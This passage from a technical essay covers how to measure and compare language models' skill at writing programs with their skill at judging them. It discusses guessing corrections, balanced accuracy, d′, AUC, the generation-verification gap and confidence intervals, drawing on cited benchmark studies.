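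Hiding the author's identity is also a sensible precaution, though the evidence for it is mixed. *Who Flips?* (2026) found that seven models were on average 7.1 percentage points more likely to change an answer when the prompt presented the opposing argument as the model's own earlier work. Khullar and colleagues found that just telling a model it had written a patch made little difference to how it rated the patch.

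A new session should not change what the judge knows about the task. In Song's experiments, the reviewer in the original session could see the request behind the work, while the reviewer in the new session saw only the finished work. Any difference between them could come from the session or from the missing request. In the imagined study, every judge should receive the full problem statement and the program.

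The researcher should test each judge in two ways. In one, the judge receives the problem and the program together. In the other, it solves the problem before seeing the program, then receives its own solution and the program in a new session. Both tests should have the same total token limit, so that solving first doesn't just give the judge more reasoning. The researcher can run the judge's solution against the tests to check whether it solved the problem. If solving first makes its verdicts more accurate on the problems it solves, the model had a skill it wasn't using when it judged without solving first. Without this comparison, the researcher could mistake a failure to work out the problem for an inability to recognize a faulty program.

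Solving the problem first won't help much if the model makes the same mistake twice. When Jin and colleagues had models answer questions again without showing them their earlier wrong answers, 79.0% of the new answers matched or were compatible with the original errors. The questions were about medical images, and the figure for programs could be quite different.

### Separating planning, coding and testing

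A model can fail to write a correct program because it doesn't know a suitable algorithm or because it makes a mistake when turning the algorithm into code. Hadhoud, Elsetohy and colleagues (2026), in *Idea First, Code Later*, separated these causes using 83 contest problems and 19 models. Each model wrote code directly, then from a plan that it had written, and then from an expert's plan:

| Model | Direct | With its own plan | With an expert's plan |
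|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 67.5% | 68.7% | 83.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16.9% | 19.3% | 48.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 28.9% | 45.8% | 43.4% |
| Average of 19 models | 23.2% | 23.1% | 37.7% |

On average, having the models write a plan first made no difference, but giving them an expert's plan raised the success rate by 14.5 points. Many failures therefore came from not having a good plan. Even with the expert's plan, the models still failed on most problems, which Hadhoud and colleagues attribute to difficulty implementing it. But DeepSeek-R1 did slightly better with its own plans, so some failures may come from plans that were correct but hard for that particular model to follow.

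*SWE-PROOF* found a similar pattern with formal specifications. Claude Opus 4.8 solved 85.0% of the issues unaided, about the same share when it wrote its own specification, and 95.1% when it received a correct one. In a separate test, only 56% of the specifications it wrote passed an audit. Most of the others failed because they left out part of the required behavior.

*Coding Triangle* measures planning, coding and testing separately. Zhang and colleagues had models explain how to solve each AtCoder problem, write a program for it, and write inputs for testing other people's programs. A set of inputs counted as successful only if it exposed every wrong human submission. Scores for explanations and code fell as the problems got harder, but test input scores dipped on medium problems and recovered on the hardest ones. An official explanation of the solution helped models write programs but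 didn't significantly improve their test inputs, whereas a correct program did. Writing good tests therefore seems to require something other than knowing how to solve the problem. The explanation scores are less reliable than the others because a model, o3-mini, assigned them, so they depend on the skill at judging that such a study is meant to measure.

The models' programs passed tests written by the same model more often than they passed the official tests. The difference was as large as 40 percentage points when the model wrote both the inputs and the expected outputs, but at most 5 points when a trusted solution supplied the outputs. Researchers who let models write tests should therefore have them write only the inputs and get the expected outputs from a trusted solution.

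On 60 of the problems, the imagined study could have each model write programs and judge them, both with and without an expert's plan. If the plan improved both skills, the lack of an algorithm was probably limiting both. If it improved only writing, the difficulty in judging probably lies in tracing what the program does or in finding inputs that break it. To distinguish between these, the researcher could give the judge an input on which a wrong program fails and ask what the program outputs. If the judge had accepted the program but now answers correctly, it can trace the code and probably had failed to find that input.

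## How should the two scores be compared?

Suppose a model solves 60 of 100 programming problems and gives the right verdict on 300 of 400 programs written to solve them. It scores 60% for writing and 75% for judging, but the higher judging score doesn't mean it judges better than it writes, because guessing gets half the verdicts right but almost never produces a working program.

### Correcting for guessing

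A simple correction assumes that a judge either knows the right verdict or tosses a coin. If it knows the verdict for a share *k* of the programs, its accuracy is *k* + (1 − *k*)/2, so an accuracy of 75% means that *k* is 50%. More generally, if guessing scores *g*, a score of *s* becomes

$$\frac{s-g}{1-g}.$$

For writing, *g* is about zero, so the 60% stays as it is. The model now seems better at writing, by 60% to 50%.

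Even the corrected scores don't establish which skill is stronger. The correction gives both tests the same zero and the same maximum, but scores in between still depend on how hard each test is. If all the wrong programs crashed on the first input, the same model might judge 95% of programs correctly, or 90% after the correction. If they were all nearly correct, it might judge 60% correctly, or 20% after the correction. Its writing score would be 60% in both cases. The correction also assumes that a judge either knows the answer or guesses, but some wrong programs mislead judges. On the hardest pairs in CodeJudgeBench, two models scored below the 50% expected from guessing.

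Comparing models with each other is safer, since they all take the same two tests. If a second model also solves 60% of the problems but judges 85% of the programs correctly, it judges code better than the first model and writes it equally well, however hard either test is.

### Balanced accuracy

Ordinary accuracy depends on the base rate. Balanced accuracy removes this dependence by averaging the true positive rate and the true negative rate, so a judge that accepts everything scores 50% on any set of programs. Correcting it for guessing gives

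$$J = \text{true positive rate} + \text{true negative rate} - 1,$$

which statisticians call Youden's J.

Suppose judge A accepts 90% of correct programs and rejects 50% of wrong ones, while judge B accepts 70% of correct programs and rejects 70% of wrong ones. Both have a balanced accuracy of 70% and a J of 0.4.

*Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) shows that when a judge's verdicts are used to compare two generators, the measured difference in their success rates is the real difference multiplied by J. Suppose 60% of one generator's programs are correct and 40% of another's. Judge A accepts 74% of the first generator's programs and 66% of the second's, while judge B accepts 54% and 46%. Both judges have a J of 0.4, so both shrink the real difference of 20 points to 8. In 100,000 simulated comparisons, choosing among three judges by balanced accuracy picked the one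 that ranked models best 75.2% of the time, compared with 67.5% for accuracy and 61.7% for F1.

F1 is a poor measure here because it ignores wrong programs that the judge correctly rejects. If 60% of programs are correct, a judge that accepts every program gets an F1 of 0.75, slightly more than judge B's 0.74. Cohen's kappa corrects for chance agreement but still depends on the base rate. Judge A's kappa is 0.40 when half the programs are correct and 0.14 when a tenth are, so kappas from different test sets aren't directly comparable.

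### The sensitivity index d′

Balanced accuracy treats a gain from 50% to 70% on one rate as equal to a gain from 70% to 90% on the other. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study perception, gives a reason to treat them differently. It models a judge as assigning each program an internal score and accepting the program if the score is above a threshold. The scores of correct programs form one bell curve and those of wrong programs another. The sensitivity index d′ is the distance between the centers of the two curves, in standard deviations:

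$$d' = z(\text{true positive rate}) - z(1 - \text{true negative rate}).$$

Here *z*(*p*) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share *p* of the area to its left. For judge A, *z*(0.9) is 1.28 and *z*(0.5) is 0, so d′ is 1.28. For judge B, *z*(0.7) is 0.524 and *z*(0.3) is −0.524, so d′ is 1.05. Judge A has the higher d′ because high rates are harder to improve. Moving from 70% to 90% takes 0.76 standard deviations, compared with 0.52 for moving from 50% to 70%.

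In this model, judge A is better at telling correct programs from wrong ones but has a lenient threshold. With a threshold strict enough to reject 70% of wrong programs, as judge B does, it would still accept 78% of correct ones.

All this assumes that the two bell curves are equally wide. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (Cacioli, 2026) tested this assumption on three small models answering factual questions, using the probability each model assigned to its answer as the score. In all 42 conditions, the scores were more spread out for right answers than for wrong ones.

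With programs, the scores of the wrong ones could well be more spread out instead, since wrong programs range from hopeless to nearly correct. If their scores were more than about 1.44 times as spread out as those of correct programs, judge B would be better at telling correct programs from wrong ones. We can't work out how spread out the scores are from a single pair of rates, so we can't tell which judge is better from d′ alone.

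### The area under the ROC curve

Researchers can avoid the assumption by asking the judge for a score instead of a yes or no. They then move the threshold through all the scores and, at each point, plot the share of correct programs accepted against the share of wrong ones accepted. This is the ROC curve, and the area under it is the AUC, the measure already used for judges of patches. The formula in *Parallel Test-Time Scaling with Multi-Sequence Verifiers* (2026) counts ties as half:

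$$\text{AUC} = P(s_{\text{correct}} > s_{\text{wrong}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(s_{\text{correct}} = s_{\text{wrong}}).$$

Suppose three correct programs score 9, 7 and 4, and two wrong ones score 8 and 4. There are six pairs of one correct and one wrong program. The correct program scores higher in three and ties in one, which counts as half, so the AUC is 3.5/6, or 58%.

Judges A and B answer only yes or no, so the AUC for each is the same as its balanced accuracy, 70%. If their internal scores followed equally wide bell curves, the AUCs of those scores would be 82% for A and 77% for B. Asking both judges for scores would show whether A has this advantage.

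A judge's AUC should be calculated separately for each problem, because otherwise the judge can raise it just by recognizing easy problems. On real software issues from SWE-bench Verified, Iyengar found an AUC of 0.79 when comparing attempts across all the issues, but 0.75 when comparing attempts at the same issue, which is the relevant figure for choosing among attempts.

The AUC covers every threshold, but a particular use may depend on only part of the curve. In *ROC-n-reroll*, Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025) prove that when a system keeps the highest-scoring of very many attempts, only the judge's strictest thresholds matter. Suppose 20% of attempts at a problem are correct. If one judge, at its strictest thresholds, is ten times as likely to accept a correct attempt as a wrong one, the chosen attempt will be correct about 71% of the time when the number of attempts is very large.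 If a second judge is only three times as likely to do so, the figure is 43%, even if its AUC is larger. Dorner and colleagues also found judges that did equally well with a few attempts at a math problem but differed with many, so a small trial may not show which judge to use on a large scale.

### Why the better judge depends on the use

Here is how judges A and B would do on 100 programs, 60 of them correct:

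| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct programs accepted | 54 of 60 | 42 of 60 |
| Wrong programs accepted | 20 of 40 | 12 of 40 |
| Balanced accuracy | 70% | 70% |
| d′ | 1.28 | 1.05 |
| Accuracy | 74% | 70% |
| Accepted programs that are correct | 73% | 78% |
| Rejected programs that are wrong | 77% | 61% |

Judge A has the higher d′, but the programs that judge B accepts are more often correct. This can happen because d′ estimates how well a judge could separate programs at any threshold, while the share of accepted programs that are correct depends on the threshold the judge actually uses. The odds that a program is correct start at 60 to 40, or 1.5. Acceptance multiplies these odds by the rate at which the judge accepts correct programs divided by the rate at which it accepts wrong ones. For A this ratio is 0.9/0.5, or 1.8, which raises the odds to 2.7, or 73%. For B it is 0.7/0.3,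 or 2.33, which raises them to 3.5, or 78%. These ratios don't depend on the base rate, so B's acceptances are more reliable than A's at any base rate. By the same reasoning, A's rejections are more reliable than B's at any base rate.

At the stricter threshold from the bell-curve model, 79% of the programs A accepted would be correct, slightly more than B's 78%. But a judge that answers only yes or no has no threshold to adjust. A stricter prompt might have a similar effect, or it might change how well the judge tells correct programs from incorrect ones.

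The choice between A and B as they stand depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is. In the table, B accepts 8 fewer wrong programs than A but rejects 12 more correct ones. B is therefore the better choice if accepting a wrong program is more than 1.5 times as harmful as rejecting a correct one.

The comparison also depends on what happens after the judge rejects an attempt. Iyengar had a judge filter attempts at SWE-bench Verified issues. With only one attempt per issue, the filter lowered the success rate from 32.5% to 25.1%, because it discarded correct patches and had nothing to replace them with. A lenient threshold worked best with two attempts, and a stricter one worked best with four or more.

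### Putting both skills on one scale

If a judge chooses among several attempts at each problem, its skill shows up in the same unit as the generator's, the share of problems solved. *Self-[In]Correct* used this idea to subtract a random attempt's score from the score of the model's choice. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, define a more general version, the generation-verification gap. (This is a different Song from the one who tested reviews in new sessions.) For a generator *f* and a judge *g*, it is

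$$\text{gap}(f,g) = S(f \text{ after filtering by } g) - S(f),$$

where *S* is the average success rate. The definition also covers judges that give some attempts more weight instead of discarding the others. In the main experiments, each model wrote 128 answers to every math question, and the researchers compared the accuracy of the answers that passed the judge's filter with the accuracy of all of them.

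On a problem where 60% of attempts are correct, the gap is 13 points (73% − 60%) for judge A and 18 points for judge B. The two judges could have the same balanced accuracy and still improve a generator by different amounts.

Song and colleagues found that the gap grew with the judge's ability and shrank as the generator improved. A small gap can therefore mean that the judge is poor or that the generator's answers needed little correction. To allow for this, they also divide the gain on each problem by the distance from a perfect score, which gives 32% for A and 44% for B in the example. This relative gap rose steadily with the computation used to train a model, at least for some ways of judging, but the plain gap did not. With nearly every method, the smallest models gained nothing from judging their own answers.

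A perfect score is out of reach, though, if every attempt at a problem is wrong. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, uses the best available attempt as the maximum instead:

$$\text{share recovered} = \frac{\text{judge's choice} - \text{random choice}}{\text{perfect choice} - \text{random choice}}.$$

It is zero for a judge that chooses at random and 100% for one that finds a correct attempt whenever there is one.

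The term "generation-verification gap" also has a nearly opposite meaning. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2025) uses it for the improvement that a perfect choice would bring over the judge's choice. A large gap in this sense is bad, whereas it is good by Song and colleagues' definition.

### How much do judges recover?

Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, applied a judge to the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified. Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and MiniMax M2.5 each made one attempt at every issue, and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose among the three. On Terminal-Bench V2, a set of tasks that agents carry out by typing commands, it chose among five attempts by GPT-5.5. The table also includes the contest problems from *JURIST*, where a trained judge chose among four attempts:

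| Test | Random choice | Judge's choice | Perfect choice | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 76.1% | 78.2% | 84.4% | 25% |
| Terminal-Bench V2 | 83.1% | 86.5% | 92.1% | 38% |
| LiveCodeBench (*JURIST*) | 76.0% | 84.7% | 87.0% | 79% |

Kwok and colleagues' method recovers a quarter of the possible improvement, so their description of this as "a large portion" is generous. On SWE-bench Verified, Opus 4.5 alone solved 76.8% of issues, so always using its attempt would have recovered 8% of the possible improvement without any judging. Choosing attempts with the judge solved only seven more issues, or 1.4 percentage points. When attempts come from different generators, a judge's results should be compared with the best single generator as well as with a random choice.

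The judge in *JURIST* recovered far more, but this doesn't show that its method is better, because the judge was trained for the task and contest programs are much shorter than changes to a real repository.

A judge can look much better when measured by the correlation between its scores and the true ones than by the share of the possible improvement that its choices recover. Landesberg had GPT-5 score four replies to each of 5,000 chatbot prompts. GPT-5's scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference ratings, but its choices recovered only 21.0% of the possible improvement. Most of the variation in both sets of scores was between prompts, and knowing that all the replies to a prompt are poor doesn't help in choosing one. Among replies to the same prompt, the correlation was 0.27.

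Ties also contributed, since two replies to the same prompt got the same score about two thirds of the time. In a separate test on pairs of replies, GPT-5 recovered 21.1% by scoring each reply and 61.2% by comparing them directly. About 7% of these pairs contained a deliberately bad reply, which raised both figures.

Kwok and colleagues reduce ties in another way. They average all the possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge gives each, instead of using only the most likely score. In one Terminal-Bench task, an ordinary judge with a five-point scale scored the correct attempt higher in 12 of 100 runs and tied in the other 88. Averaging over a 20-point scale scored the correct attempt higher in 77 runs and lower in 23. Comparing 12% with 77% overstates the improvement, because a coin toss would resolve about half the ties correctly. If each tie counts as half, the improvement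 is from 56% to 77%.

### How certain are the scores?

A judge that is right about 70% of 400 programs would probably get a slightly different score on another 400. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends reporting this uncertainty with the usual standard error. For a proportion *p* measured on *n* independent items,

$$\text{standard error} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.7 \times 0.3}{400}} \approx 2.3 \text{ points}.$$

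The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way, or about 4.5 points.

The two rates are less certain than the overall accuracy because each is calculated from only some of the programs. If 200 of the 400 are correct, judge A's true positive rate is 90% ± 4.2 points and its true negative rate is 50% ± 6.9 points. Its d′ is 1.28 ± 0.29 and judge B's is 1.05 ± 0.26, so with 400 programs A's apparent advantage could easily be due to chance.

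Programs for the same problem aren't independent either. A judge that misreads a problem may misjudge every program written for it. If a test has *m* programs per problem and the correlation between verdicts on the same problem is *r*, the standard error grows by a factor of

$$\sqrt{1 + (m-1)r}.$$

With four programs for each of 100 problems and a correlation of 0.3 between whether verdicts on the same problem are right, the interval widens from ±4.5 points to ±6.2. If the verdicts on each problem were always all right or all wrong, the 400 programs would give only as much information as 100 programs for different problems, and the interval would be ±9.0. Miller found that accounting for such groups tripled the standard error on one reading benchmark with many questions about each passage.

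More attempts per problem make the writing score more precise. In Miller's example, where the chances of solving the problems are spread evenly from 0 to 1, making two attempts per problem instead of one cuts the score's variance by a third, and making four cuts it by half. Extra attempts can't cut it by more than two thirds, because the rest comes from which problems happen to be in the test, and only adding problems reduces that part.

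When two judges see the same programs, a paired comparison uses the difference between their results on each program. Suppose they score 70% and 75% on 400 independent programs. Ignoring the pairing gives a difference of 5 ± 6.2 points (95% interval). If the correlation between their results is 0.5, the paired comparison gives 5 ± 4.4 points, which is enough to conclude that the second judge is better.

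By the same method, the seven extra issues in Kwok and colleagues' SWE-bench result are weak evidence that using the judge is better than using Opus 4.5 alone. Opus failed on 38 issues that at least one of the other two generators solved. If the judge gained 20 of these but lost 13 other issues by passing over a correct Opus patch, its lead would be 1.4 ± 2.2 points. The lead would be clearly more than chance only if the judge's results differed from Opus's on about ten issues or fewer.

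For measures such as d′, AUC and the share recovered, a bootstrap is easier. The researcher draws a new set of problems at random from the original set, allowing repeats and keeping each problem's programs and verdicts together, then recalculates the measure. After 1,000 repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form the interval. Landesberg resampled by prompt and got an interval of 18.9% to 23.3% for the 21.0% recovered. The Python library *evalci* (2026) provides clustered and paired error bars for this kind of data.

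### What to publish

A study of both skills should report the true positive rate, the true negative rate and the base rate, because readers can calculate most other measures from these three. A single figure for bias isn't enough because, as Crupi and colleagues point out, their measure of bias can be zero even when the verdicts are wrong. For example, a judge that accepts five wrong programs and rejects five correct ones has zero bias and zero accuracy.

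The rates should also be reported separately for each generator. The imagined study in the previous section would have 36 pairs of rates, one for each combination of six judges and six generators. Iyengar found that HumanEval's original tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs written by Vicuna-7B, an early open model, and 31% of those written by GPT-4o. An average over generators would hide this difference and would depend on the mix of generators.

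These figures are compatible with Stroebl and colleagues' finding that the accepted programs of weaker models were more often wrong. They give the share of wrong programs that the tests accepted, whereas Stroebl and colleagues' finding is about the share of accepted programs that were wrong. Suppose a weak model writes correct programs 10% of the time and a strong one 90% of the time, and the tests accept all the correct ones. With the rates that Iyengar found, 88% of the weak model's accepted programs would be correct and 97% of the strong model's, because the strong model writes so few wrong programs.

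If the judge gives scores, the study should publish those too. Iyengar also looked at 19 scoring models that rated math answers by a large and a small Llama model. With a fixed threshold, 16 of the 19 accepted more of the large model's wrong answers than of the small model's. Only 9 did when Iyengar set a separate threshold for each generator so that 90% of its correct answers passed. The scoring models had generally given the large model's answers higher scores, right or wrong, and were no worse at telling its right answers from its wrong ones, which verdicts alone couldn't have shown.

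Comparing writing with judging requires one more table, which crosses the problems that the model solved with the programs that it judged correctly. Here is how it might look for the model that solved 60% and judged 75% correctly, with two correct and two wrong programs for each problem:

| | Correct programs accepted | Wrong programs rejected | All correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 problems it solved | 114 of 120 (95%) | 78 of 120 (65%) | 192 of 240 (80%) |
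| 40 problems it didn't solve | 60 of 80 (75%) | 48 of 80 (60%) | 108 of 160 (68%) |
| All 100 problems | 174 of 200 (87%) | 126 of 200 (63%) | 300 of 400 (75%) |

The solve-to-judge gap is 20%, and the correlation between solving and judging is 0.14. Readers can also calculate the partial correlation and the highest correlation these totals allow. When the model had solved the problem, it accepted far more of the correct programs but rejected only slightly more of the wrong ones. More training in solving might therefore do little to stop it from accepting faulty code.

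The simplest way to make all of this available is to publish a file with one row per verdict. Each row would list the problem, the generator, the judge, whether the program is correct, the judge's verdict and score, and how often the judge solved the problem in its own attempts.
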